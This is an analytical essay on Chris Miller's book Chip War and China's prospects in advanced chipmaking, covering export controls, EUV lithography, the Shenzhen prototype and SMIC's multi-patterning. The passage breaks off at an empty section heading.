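# Chris Miller's Chip War and his view of China's prospects in advanced chips

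## What Chip War argues

Chris Miller is an economic historian who teaches at Tufts University's Fletcher School. His book *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, came out in October 2022. Its central claim is that advanced chips depend on a few firms, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, whose capabilities others have found extremely hard to copy. China imports most of its advanced chips and has spent heavily to change that, so the book also makes a case about how far China can get by itself.

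Miller came to the subject through his work on Russia, the topic of all three earlier books listed in MIT's notice for a talk on *Chip War*. He told David Sacks, in *The War Over the World’s Most Critical Technology*, that he wanted to know why a state that launched the first satellite "utterly failed at producing computing power". He told Ezra Klein, in *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, that he finished writing in early 2022. The book therefore could not assess the sweeping export controls aimed at China that the US government announced on 7 October 2022, days after the book reached shops. These are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools and related services abroad. *Chip War* became a bestseller and won the Financial Times prize for business book of the year.

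### Making an advanced chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny switches whose on and off states represent the 1s and 0s of computing. The main processor of the iPhone 12 has 11.8 billion transistors. Engineers at a company such as Apple or Nvidia lay out the circuits with specialised software, almost all of which comes from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The engineers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, mostly from American and British owners.

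The finished design goes to a chip factory, called a fab. Some companies, such as Intel, run fabs for their own designs. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Miller said in the Sacks interview that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. China's leading foundry is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips for Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company.

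A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds chips on it in layers. Deposition machines lay down a film that can be only a few atoms thick. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on it. Etching machines then cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and measuring tools check for errors a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. The fab repeats this cycle many times. The last steps are testing, cutting and packaging, which gives each chip a casing and electrical connections. AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, that companies use to train and run AI models. Their packaging also places high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. The yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work,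 largely determines whether a fab makes money.

Lithography limits how small a chip's features can be, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Advanced "immersion" deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells, use 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can still make finer features through multi-patterning, which prints a single layer in several passes, but this costs more and introduces more errors. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node, such as "7-nanometre" or "5-nanometre". A smaller number means a newer generation, though it no longer matches any measured length on the chip.

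The main suppliers of the other machines are three American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research (deposition and etching) and KLA (inspection and measurement), and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron competes in deposition and etching and leads in the equipment that coats wafers for lithography. Packaging is less concentrated, and firms in Taiwan, China and Malaysia do much of it. In his lecture *Chip War 2.0*, Miller (2024) stressed that no country, including the United States, covers the whole sequence. Many of the steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or countries that those few can deny everyone else access.

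### From computing power to leverage

Miller begins with political power. *The Revolution's Frail Foundation* (Hendricks and Miller, 2024) reprints the book's introduction, where he writes that the rivalry between the US and China "may well be determined by computing power". His best evidence is military, including the case of the Thanh Hóa Bridge in North Vietnam, which the London Review of Books retells in its review *Chip War* (2023). American aircraft missed the bridge with all 638 bombs they aimed at it in 1965, but destroyed it in 1972 with the same kind of bomb fitted with Texas Instruments chips. American planners then built a strategy around precision weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers. On the economic side, Miller points out that most of the world's output now comes from devices that need chips, and that China spends more on importing chips than oil.

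Miller argues that so few firms are left because each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory, and only a firm that sells in enormous volume can pay for one. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, which consists largely of extracts from the book, includes the example of GlobalFoundries, the biggest American foundry. GlobalFoundries had bought EUV machines and spent $1.5 billion developing a 7-nanometre process, but its managers cancelled the programme in 2018 because they concluded that a medium-sized foundry could never recover the cost. The number of firms making the main type of memory chip has also fallen, from dozens to three.

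A newcomer needs more than money to displace an established chipmaker. Firms that make more chips get better yields, and much of what they learn stays in their engineers' heads. Even with the same machines and budget, a newcomer would start with worse yields, and therefore higher costs, than the established firm.

Kenneth Flamm (2024), in an academic review of *Chip War*, gives figures for the industry's concentration. In 1965 there were 17 American producers of integrated circuits, and a leading production line cost about $1 million. By 2001 some three dozen firms worldwide worked at the leading edge, where a factory cost $2 billion. Now there are three, and a line costs around $15 billion. Flamm complains that the book does not notice this concentration and never considers learning curves, the fall in unit cost as a producer's total output grows. The first complaint seems too harsh, since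 in the extracts in Energy Skeptic Miller writes that the number of firms making advanced logic chips "has shrunk relentlessly" and ties yield to volume. Flamm has a stronger case for wanting the economics worked out, because without them a reader cannot tell how large the incumbents' advantage is or how much subsidy it would take to overcome it.

Concentration also gives governments leverage. When only one firm can perform a step, a government with authority over that firm can cut off a customer anywhere. The book's example is Huawei, which lost access to advanced chips in 2020 because TSMC could not make them without American machinery and Huawei could not design them without American software. Huawei's sales slumped, and whole product lines became impossible to produce. But the United States needs other governments' agreement for a complete cut-off. Miller notes that Japan makes some machinery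 comparable to the American tools, so Japan would have to agree, as would the Netherlands for EUV.

### Why copying kept the Soviet Union behind

The book's main historical case is the Soviet Union, which had first-rate physicists and took chips seriously from the start. Two American engineers who had defected, Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, helped persuade its leaders to build Zelenograd, a closed city modelled on Silicon Valley. But the official in charge of the industry, who in Miller's words "called the shots behind a ministerial desk in Moscow", made it policy to copy American chips. The KGB set up Directorate T to steal the technology.

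The first reason the policy failed was timing. Moore's law, in its usual form, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a team needs four years to obtain a chip, work out its structure and put a copy into production, the copy will have a quarter as many transistors as the newest chips then on sale. More generally, if transistor counts double every T years, a copier that lags by L years is behind by a factor of 2^(L/T). The copier can reduce that factor only by shortening the lag, not by stealing more chips, and a policy of waiting for the next American product makes some lag unavoidable.

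It is also hard to learn how to make a chip by studying a stolen one. Brennan Gallagher (2023), reviewing *Chip War* in a military journal, treats this as central to the book's case, noting that Soviet spies obtained the most advanced American chips but Soviet factories could not reproduce the precise manufacturing behind them. Flamm adds that Western toolmaking and materials were meanwhile becoming separate industries, so the Soviets had more to buy or steal every year. According to Big Think, the CIA also ensured that many of the chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty. In the same article, Miller tells Freethink that the "vast civilian market" in the US was critical. Consumer sales paid for research and gave American factories practice at high-volume production, and Soviet producers had no comparable sales.

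Flamm doubts that the Soviet failure was as complete as Miller suggests. CIA analysts compared chips on commercial sale, not military prototypes, and the National Security Agency (NSA) rated Soviet microelectronics more highly than the CIA did. In the mid-1980s the NSA found eavesdropping devices in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow, with circuits that impressed its engineers. Declassified CIA estimates held that the Soviet military got the imported equipment it needed, at very high cost, while civilian industry faced shortages. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Miller's, that copying did not produce a competitive industry but may have supplied chips for a modest number of weapons.

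Only some of the reasons apply to China. Any latecomer faces the problems of timing and manufacturing know-how, but China does have a large civilian market, since it assembles much of the world's electronics and buys more chips than any other country.

### China's dependence and its prospects

Miller's figures for China date from the years just before publication. China imported $260 billion of chips in 2017, more than Saudi Arabia earned from oil exports. Chinese firms held less than 1 per cent of the market for design software, 2 per cent of licensed circuit designs, 4 per cent of wafers and other materials, 1 per cent of chipmaking tools, 5 per cent of chip design and 7 per cent of fabrication, none of it at the leading edge. A Chinese study he cites estimated that Nvidia had designed as many as 95 per cent of the graphics processors running AI work in Chinese servers. Miller estimated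 that China would need half a decade to develop competitive designs and the software to go with them, and "far longer" to manufacture the chips domestically.

Miller agreed with Beijing that China's chip industry needed more money. By 2014, when China launched its national chip fund, an advanced fab cost over $10 billion, a risk only a government could take. But he objected to how officials spent the money. Provincial governors each wanted a fab and used subsidies and veiled threats to get one, which left the country with small, inefficient plants. Joint ventures with foreign firms depended on subsidies and seldom produced new technology. In the interview with Sacks, he called the Chinese government "a mediocre venture capitalist" but credited it with "some real successes", especially in chip design.

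A set of reader's extracts titled *chip war* preserves the book's key passage on how far China could get. Miller thought China might build its own EUV machine "perhaps in a decade", at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but that the machine would no longer be cutting edge by then. ASML was already preparing a successor at $300 million apiece. He considered a fully domestic supply chain "simply impossible", as Beijing recognised, and one free of American technology unrealistic. He saw better odds in storage memory, where the Wuhan firm YMTC was already a serious producer, and in the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances. The strategy+business article *A new look at the microchip’s midlife crisis* similarly describes him as expecting China to try to reduce its reliance on American imports and concentrate on areas that do not need the most advanced technology.

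Sorin Krammer, in another academic review of *Chip War*, goes further and reads Miller as saying that American bans will probably fail and "might only delay China's progress". On this reading, China differs from the Soviet Union in having more money, deeper trade links and many American-trained engineers. The forecast about EUV broadly fits this reading, since it implies that China will succeed late rather than never. But Miller wrote the book before most of the bans existed.

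### The export controls in order

In a later book chapter, Miller, in *Assessing the US-China Chip Competition*, says that the US government discovered its power over the industry almost by accident, while punishing the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE for breaking sanctions on Iran. The main steps since then are these:

- 2018–19: The Dutch government, under American pressure, declines to approve the sale of an ASML EUV machine to China.
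- May 2019 to December 2020: The US puts Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology, then bars foreign foundries from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. SMIC joins the list.
- 7 October 2022: The US restricts sales to all of China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making advanced logic and memory chips. It also forbids Americans to help such factories without a licence.
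- July and September 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands begin to require licences for advanced tools, including ASML's best immersion DUV machines.
- October 2023: The US extends its rules to the slightly weakened AI chips that Nvidia had designed for China.
- December 2024: The US adds HBM and more kinds of tool, and puts 140 more companies and other bodies on the Entity List.
- April 2025 to January 2026: The US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allows them again some months later, and then agrees to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case.

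### What the critics dispute

Much of the academic criticism concerns history outside China. Flamm finds implausible Miller's claim that the American recovery of the 1990s was due to Micron's entry into memory chips in the late 1970s, since most of the growth came from processors and other non-memory products. The book stops covering Sematech, the industry's research consortium, in 1990, three years after it began, though it lasted more than twenty. Flamm also thinks Miller mistook a Maoist slogan about every worker making transistors for actual policy. In another review, Paul Squatrito wanted more on the European Union and India. These criticisms do little to weaken the argument about chokepoints.

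Flamm fairly objects that Miller plays down the effect of Western export controls on the Soviet Union but then describes controls on China as potentially "a devastatingly powerful weapon", without saying what changed. The book does contain part of an answer. Early lithography needed little more than a microscope, visible light and photographic chemicals from Kodak, whereas EUV machines come from a single company, so by 2020 there was more that export controls could withhold. But Miller never compares the two cases directly, and readers have to work out the explanation themselves.

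Law & Liberty's hostile review, *Chipperdämmerung*, attacks the military premise, arguing that older chips, which China can make at home, are good enough for the missiles, sensors and satellites that would matter in a war near its coast. Flamm makes a similar point about Soviet weapons. The argument seems largely right for weapons already in service, but it is weaker for AI, where the amount of computing is the constraint.

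Flamm's remarks on Moore's law may matter most for China, although he does not apply them to China. He objects that Miller treats progress in chips as steady, when its pace has varied a great deal, has slowed, and no longer brings the rapid fall in prices it once did. The Soviet case depends on leading chips improving quickly. If transistor counts take four years to double instead of two, a country copying chips four years behind the leader has chips with half as many transistors as the leader's instead of a quarter, and a follower with enough money can accept that gap.

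## Copying ASML, TSMC and the US toolmakers

How far behind China stays depends largely on the machines its factories can get, and ASML's EUV machine is the hardest of these to copy. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. In 2023 Miller gave several reasons to expect that China would struggle to build its own. Chinese engineers have since built a prototype, so some of those reasons can now be checked against events.

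### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on how much blur the process can tolerate. The anonymous chip engineer Lithos Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce*, gives 0.27 as the lowest workable k for an immersion DUV machine, which means features of about 38 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines can print features of about 13 nanometres because their light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, which more than makes up for their smaller numerical aperture (0.33 against 1.35).

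No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes it from tin:

1. A nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber.
2. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet, first with a weak pulse that flattens it and then with a strong one that turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off the EUV light. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), the laser fires 50,000 times a second and the plasma reaches 200,000 degrees Celsius.
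3. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on to more mirrors. Lenses would not work, because glass absorbs EUV light. So does air, which is why the whole path has to be in a vacuum.
4. The light bounces off the mask, a reflecting plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Further mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.
5. The wafer lies on a stage that moves in step with the mask. The machine measures where the earlier layers are and lines the new one up with them. The remaining error, which engineers call overlay, can be no more than a few nanometres.

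Each mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that hits it, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. The source therefore has to be very bright, and stay bright while tin debris flies around next to the first mirror. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) says that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

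### Why ASML took three decades

Basic research on EUV began in the 1980s. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) dates the commercial effort to a 1997 industry consortium, which ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019. ASML itself dates its first working prototype to 2001, 18 years before the first commercial EUV chips.

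Some of that time went on dead ends, such as ASML's attempt to use xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. ASML also depended on suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which made its light sources.

Much of the delay in EUV came after the basic technology worked, when ASML had to make machines that could print good wafers all day at a cost customers would accept. Canon and Nikon never managed this with EUV. A toolmaker can learn how to do it only inside a working fab, where engineers run wafers, find the defects and work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused them. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the project going, and the TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

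### Miller's argument about reliability

Miller discussed China's chances in a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. He accepted that copying an EUV machine would be easier than inventing one, but thought that individual components, such as the mirrors, would be hard to reproduce. He thought it would be harder still to get hundreds of thousands of components to work at the same time, reliably enough for a fab to use the machine. If each component broke down once a year, he said, "the tool basically never works".

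Suppose a machine has N parts, each part runs for an average time T before it fails, and any failure stops the machine. The machine then runs for an average of T/N between failures. Miller's count may be high, since AI Futures Project gives a figure of more than 100,000 parts, as do Fedasiuk and Torres. But even with 100,000 parts, if each failed once a year, the machine would fail about 11 times an hour. For it to run for a week between failures, the average part would have to last 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years.

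Nobody can test a part for 1,900 years, but a company with hundreds of machines in the field can estimate such low failure rates from the few parts that break, and can redesign those parts. A laboratory with one prototype has far less data to work with.

This model is too pessimistic in some ways, because many faults do not stop a machine, some parts have backups, and engineers replace worn components during planned stops. It also leaves out repair time. A machine that fails once a week and takes five hours to fix is still available 97 per cent of the time. If each repair takes two days, the figure drops to 78 per cent. Lithos Graphien reports that ASML's immersion DUV machines exceed 97 per cent uptime and that ASML sends a crew within hours of a serious breakdown. A Chinese copy would need a similar service organisation as well as good parts.

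In another way the model is too generous, because it counts only parts that break. A component that drifts slightly with heat or vibration can leave the machine running but ruin the wafers. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) stresses this problem and argues that access to a machine can teach engineers a good deal about its components and design, but much less about how to integrate and maintain the whole system. The 1,900-year figure should not be taken literally, but Miller's underlying point seems right, because a team could reproduce nearly every part of an EUV machine and still be years from building one that a chipmaker would want.

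### TSMC, the other toolmakers and a moving target

Miller makes a similar argument about TSMC, which he considers hard to copy more because of its people than its parts. TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 interview, reports his view that every part of the manufacturing process needs its own deep specialists, and that a fab lacking a tenth of the knowledge makes chips that do not work. When TSMC opened its Arizona plant, it needed hundreds of Taiwanese engineers on site, although the plant's process was two generations behind TSMC's best. Miller concluded that a rival would have to reproduce a substantial fraction of TSMC's workforce of tens of thousands, and that hiring a few stars would not be enough.

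The Arizona case also shows that this knowledge can move. TSMC says its yields there now match those in Taiwan. Miller attributes much of SMIC's progress to engineers it recruited from Western, Taiwanese and Singaporean firms. AI Futures Project gives much of the credit to Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him. This counts slightly against Miller's view that a few key hires do not matter much, though Liang did bring a team.

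In 2023 Miller said that China was also behind, often significantly, in deposition, etching and measurement tools, each of which has tens of thousands of precision components. This part of his case has weakened somewhat, because Chinese fabs now buy many more domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers outsell KLA in etching and deposition. That is not hard to do, since KLA specialises in measurement, but the contrast with lithography is still striking. James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130.

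Finally, the leaders keep improving. The next EUV machine that ASML was preparing when Miller wrote *Chip War* has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. By the formula above, that reduces the smallest feature from about 13 nanometres to about 8. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. Miller said that if China managed to produce its own EUV machines and related tools within five years, it would "still be substantially behind the cutting edge".

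### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its main sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, said that former ASML engineers had built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

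China has been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. Some recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. Two people said the work would have been nearly impossible without veterans of ASML, which fits Miller's view that the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads.

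At the time of the report, the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because attempts to match the size of ASML's machine had failed. Its main weakness was the optics. A state institute in Changchun had brought the light into the optical system, but the team could not obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. The prototype also used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

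There are good reasons to discount Chinese announcements about lithography. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, written before the Reuters report, argues that local governments and firms exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition from Beijing. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) raises the same concern about the prototype. The concern seems less persuasive in that case, since China kept the project secret and the sources described its failings in some detail.

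A better reason for caution is that generating EUV light is still far from mass production. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the test was whether the light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not cause too much contamination. In a separate Chinese effort, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV source in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first high-volume machines had sources of about 250 watts, so, all else equal, a 15-watt machine would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer.

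Even with a brighter light source, China would still have to solve problems with the mirrors, the stage, the overlay and the light-sensitive chemicals. Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of these chemicals even for DUV. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said a Korean company could also claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

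The Reuters report does not contradict what Miller said in 2023. The five years he spoke of ran to 2028, which is also the government's target for the first working chips, and a machine that met that target would still be far behind ASML's newest. The prototype does show that China got the basic technology working sooner than many analysts had expected. Miller's comparison with the cutting edge also does not consider that a less advanced machine can still be very useful to a country that has no EUV at all.

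Another of his 2023 claims is now in some doubt. He put the likelihood of China buying EUV machines through third countries at "close to zero", because ASML makes so few, each one takes several aircraft to move, and ASML's staff are always on site. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and according to Gilli and colleagues, nobody had published supporting evidence as of late July. There is more evidence of smuggled parts, since the prototype depends on second-hand ones that intermediary companies helped to obtain.

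### Domestic DUV machines

China is much closer to making its own immersion DUV machines. A fab can use these to make 7-nanometre chips through multi-patterning, as SMIC has done with imported ones. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing them. The report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. Aishengna has absorbed teams from the two main Chinese lithography firms, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

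"Mass production" overstates the output of five machines. The source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan added that making a handful of tools is different from making ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which is essentially Miller's point about EUV. The machines are also not wholly Chinese. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* mentions critical parts from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine, which Yuliangsheng co-developed, uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

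The more important news may be that Chinese chipmakers are now willing to try domestic lithography machines. They used to avoid them because any fab that could buy from ASML got better yields by doing so. SMIC and Huawei are both testing the Yuliangsheng machine, and Huawei is investing in the suppliers and pressing fabs to take their tools. A Bernstein analyst described Huawei's role as "project management". Miller had stressed that ASML succeeded only by working closely with its users, and Huawei is trying to give Chinese toolmakers something similar.

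China may soon need its own lithography machines. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 of ASML's advanced machines are operating in China. The MATCH Act, which the Senate has attached to its defence bill, would ban further sales of immersion machines and stop ASML from servicing those already there. If Chinese toolmakers built 20 machines a year, they would need more than 17 years to replace all 350. In *The chip war’s next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026), Miller expects AI supply chains, including chipmaking tools, to become the main area of US-Chinese rivalry.

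### When China might catch up in lithography

AI Futures Project has published the most detailed public forecast of when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, making 7-nanometre chips with DUV and 5-nanometre chips with EUV. The first method adds the time the world industry needed to the date when China started. EUV took 23 years, from the consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. If China started in 2015, that gives 2038, and if it started in earnest in 2021, it gives 2044. The second method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. The Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometre production.

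| Method | Immersion DUV, 7 nm | EUV, 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Time the industry needed | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Matching ASML model | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These estimates are starting points, and they rest almost entirely on the history of one company. China knows which approaches worked, can hire people who have done the work before and has a government willing to pay. AI may also speed up the research, though the forecast includes no estimate of how much. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's did. The DUV dates look especially open to challenge. The 30 years in that calculation run from 1988, long before anyone was trying to make 7-nanometre chips, so they partly reflect how fast the whole industry moved. A follower that aims straight for 7 nanometres might need less time. The July report does not settle the matter, because a few machines under test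 are well short of large-scale use.

Other forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different milestones. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. As AI Futures Project notes, ASML's EUV machines fit that description from 2006 to 2019, so even if Patel is right about EUV, commercial production could still be a decade further off.

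In *Chip War*, Miller guessed that China might build an EUV machine in perhaps a decade, or around 2032. That was too pessimistic by several years if a prototype that produces light counts, but the AI Futures Project dates suggest it was too optimistic if the machine has to make chips commercially.

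## Huawei's 2023 phone chip and the argument over export controls

In mid-2023 Miller thought the American export controls were working well enough to be left mostly alone. He told Noahpinion that they would probably delay China's progress towards the most advanced chips. He was wary of major new controls, at least for now, because China could more easily replace less advanced American tools. He said US policy was in a "sweet spot" because the controls held China back while Chinese firms still spent many billions of dollars a year on American chips, which helped fund their American competitors. Huawei then released a phone that cast doubt on both parts of this assessment.

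### The chip in the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC made it on a 7-nanometre process called N+2. The chip included a 5G modem, which brought Huawei back into the 5G phone market after the US had largely shut it out in 2020.

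CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 but hoped to sell only 30 million in 2023, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business to save scarce chips. After the launch, Huawei raised that forecast to about 40 million.

SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, but those were for mining cryptocurrency and were simpler to make because they lacked dense memory. It had begun work on N+2 by early 2020 and bought much of the equipment legally. When the US put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, officials were to refuse licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Very few tools qualified, since a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its equipment from one generation to the next. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department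 approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

The phone is therefore weak evidence about the October 2022 controls, which came after most of this work, and about the Japanese and Dutch rules, which had barely started. It is better evidence that the earlier controls were badly drafted. The phone also did not make China self-sufficient. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometre fab needs.

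### What multi-patterning costs

At its 38-nanometre limit, an immersion DUV machine prints lines that repeat about every 77 nanometres, a distance engineers call the pitch. The finest wires in N+2 have a pitch of about 40 nanometres, so SMIC has to print them indirectly. In the usual method, the fab prints lines at twice the final pitch, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls per line to guide the etching. Repeating this gives four walls for each original line. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) sliced open a later Huawei chip and inferred that SMIC had used this fourfold method to turn a 128-nanometre pitch into one of 32.

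The extra steps take machine time. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab would have 15 immersion machines, each exposing about 165 wafer layers an hour, and that each wafer would need about 60 exposures. If the machines ran nonstop for a 30-day month (720 hours), they could process 15 × 165 × 720 / 60, or about 29,700 wafers. If a finer process needed 80 exposures per wafer, they could process only about 22,300.

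They also raise the cost of each wafer. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5-nanometre chips without EUV would increase lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent. Since lithography is about 30 per cent of the total, the whole process would cost nearly 20 per cent more.

The larger cost may come from yield, the share of chips that work. In a simple model, yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that D was about 0.14 for N+2, roughly double TSMC's figure. The table uses these defect rates for a phone chip of 1.4 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's recent ones, and a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres. The last row also assumes that the Chinese wafer costs 20 per cent more.

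| | Phone chip | Large AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Yield with 0.07 defects per cm² | 91% | 57% |
| Yield with 0.14 defects per cm² | 82% | 33% |
| Extra cost per working chip | 32% | 110% |

This is only an illustration, because it combines a 7-nanometre defect rate with a 5-nanometre cost estimate and ignores chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power. The defect rate is also hearsay. Some commentators put the yield of the Kirin 9000S at 10 per cent, which would imply about 12 times as many defects for a chip of 1.4 square centimetres. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure because the chip's structures looked clean under the microscope and performance varied little from phone to phone.

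The pattern in the table should hold even if the numbers are off. A company with no other supplier can accept a phone processor that costs a third more, especially if government subsidies to the foundry keep the selling price down. The same defects reduce yields much more for large AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) likewise argues that SMIC's newest process is good enough for phones but would give low yields on data-centre chips.

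### How far SMIC has taken DUV since

That newest process, N+3, reached the market in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7-nanometre process that uses some EUV. N+3 has finer wires in its lowest layer than Intel's latest processors, but one dimension is a poor measure of a whole process.

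Matching N6's density has not made Huawei's chips competitive with the best. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core on a standard type of test, while using 1 watt to the Huawei core's 4.5. Some of that difference is due to Huawei's designs, but Apple also benefits from much newer TSMC processes.

The last two rows of the table are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what SMIC might do next without EUV, not SMIC's announced plans.

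| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Similar density to | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 113 | TSMC N6 | Fourfold patterning of the finest wires |
| N+4 | 138 | TSMC N5 | Fourfold patterning of more layers, tighter transistor spacing |
| N+5 | 164 | Intel 18A's high-performance version | Power wiring on the back of the wafer |

They consider each change plausible by itself but expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, with less room for error. Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that going much further would be economically viable. A government that wants the chips for strategic reasons may pay for them anyway.

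Huawei is meanwhile trying to increase density by stacking. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, released in October 2026, has two pieces of silicon bonded face to face, with most of the computing circuits on one and the memory caches on the other. This shortens the wires between them. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper piece uses N+3 and the lower one N+2, although neither company has confirmed this. So far the chip is for expensive phones. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that it powers the 9,499-yuan Mate 90 Pro Max, while the basic Mate 90 still has the Kirin 9030.

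Huawei's roadmap projects 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but that figure includes the transistors in every layer of the stack. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD chip due in 2026 will have 460 million per square millimetre by the same method.

### Had the controls failed?

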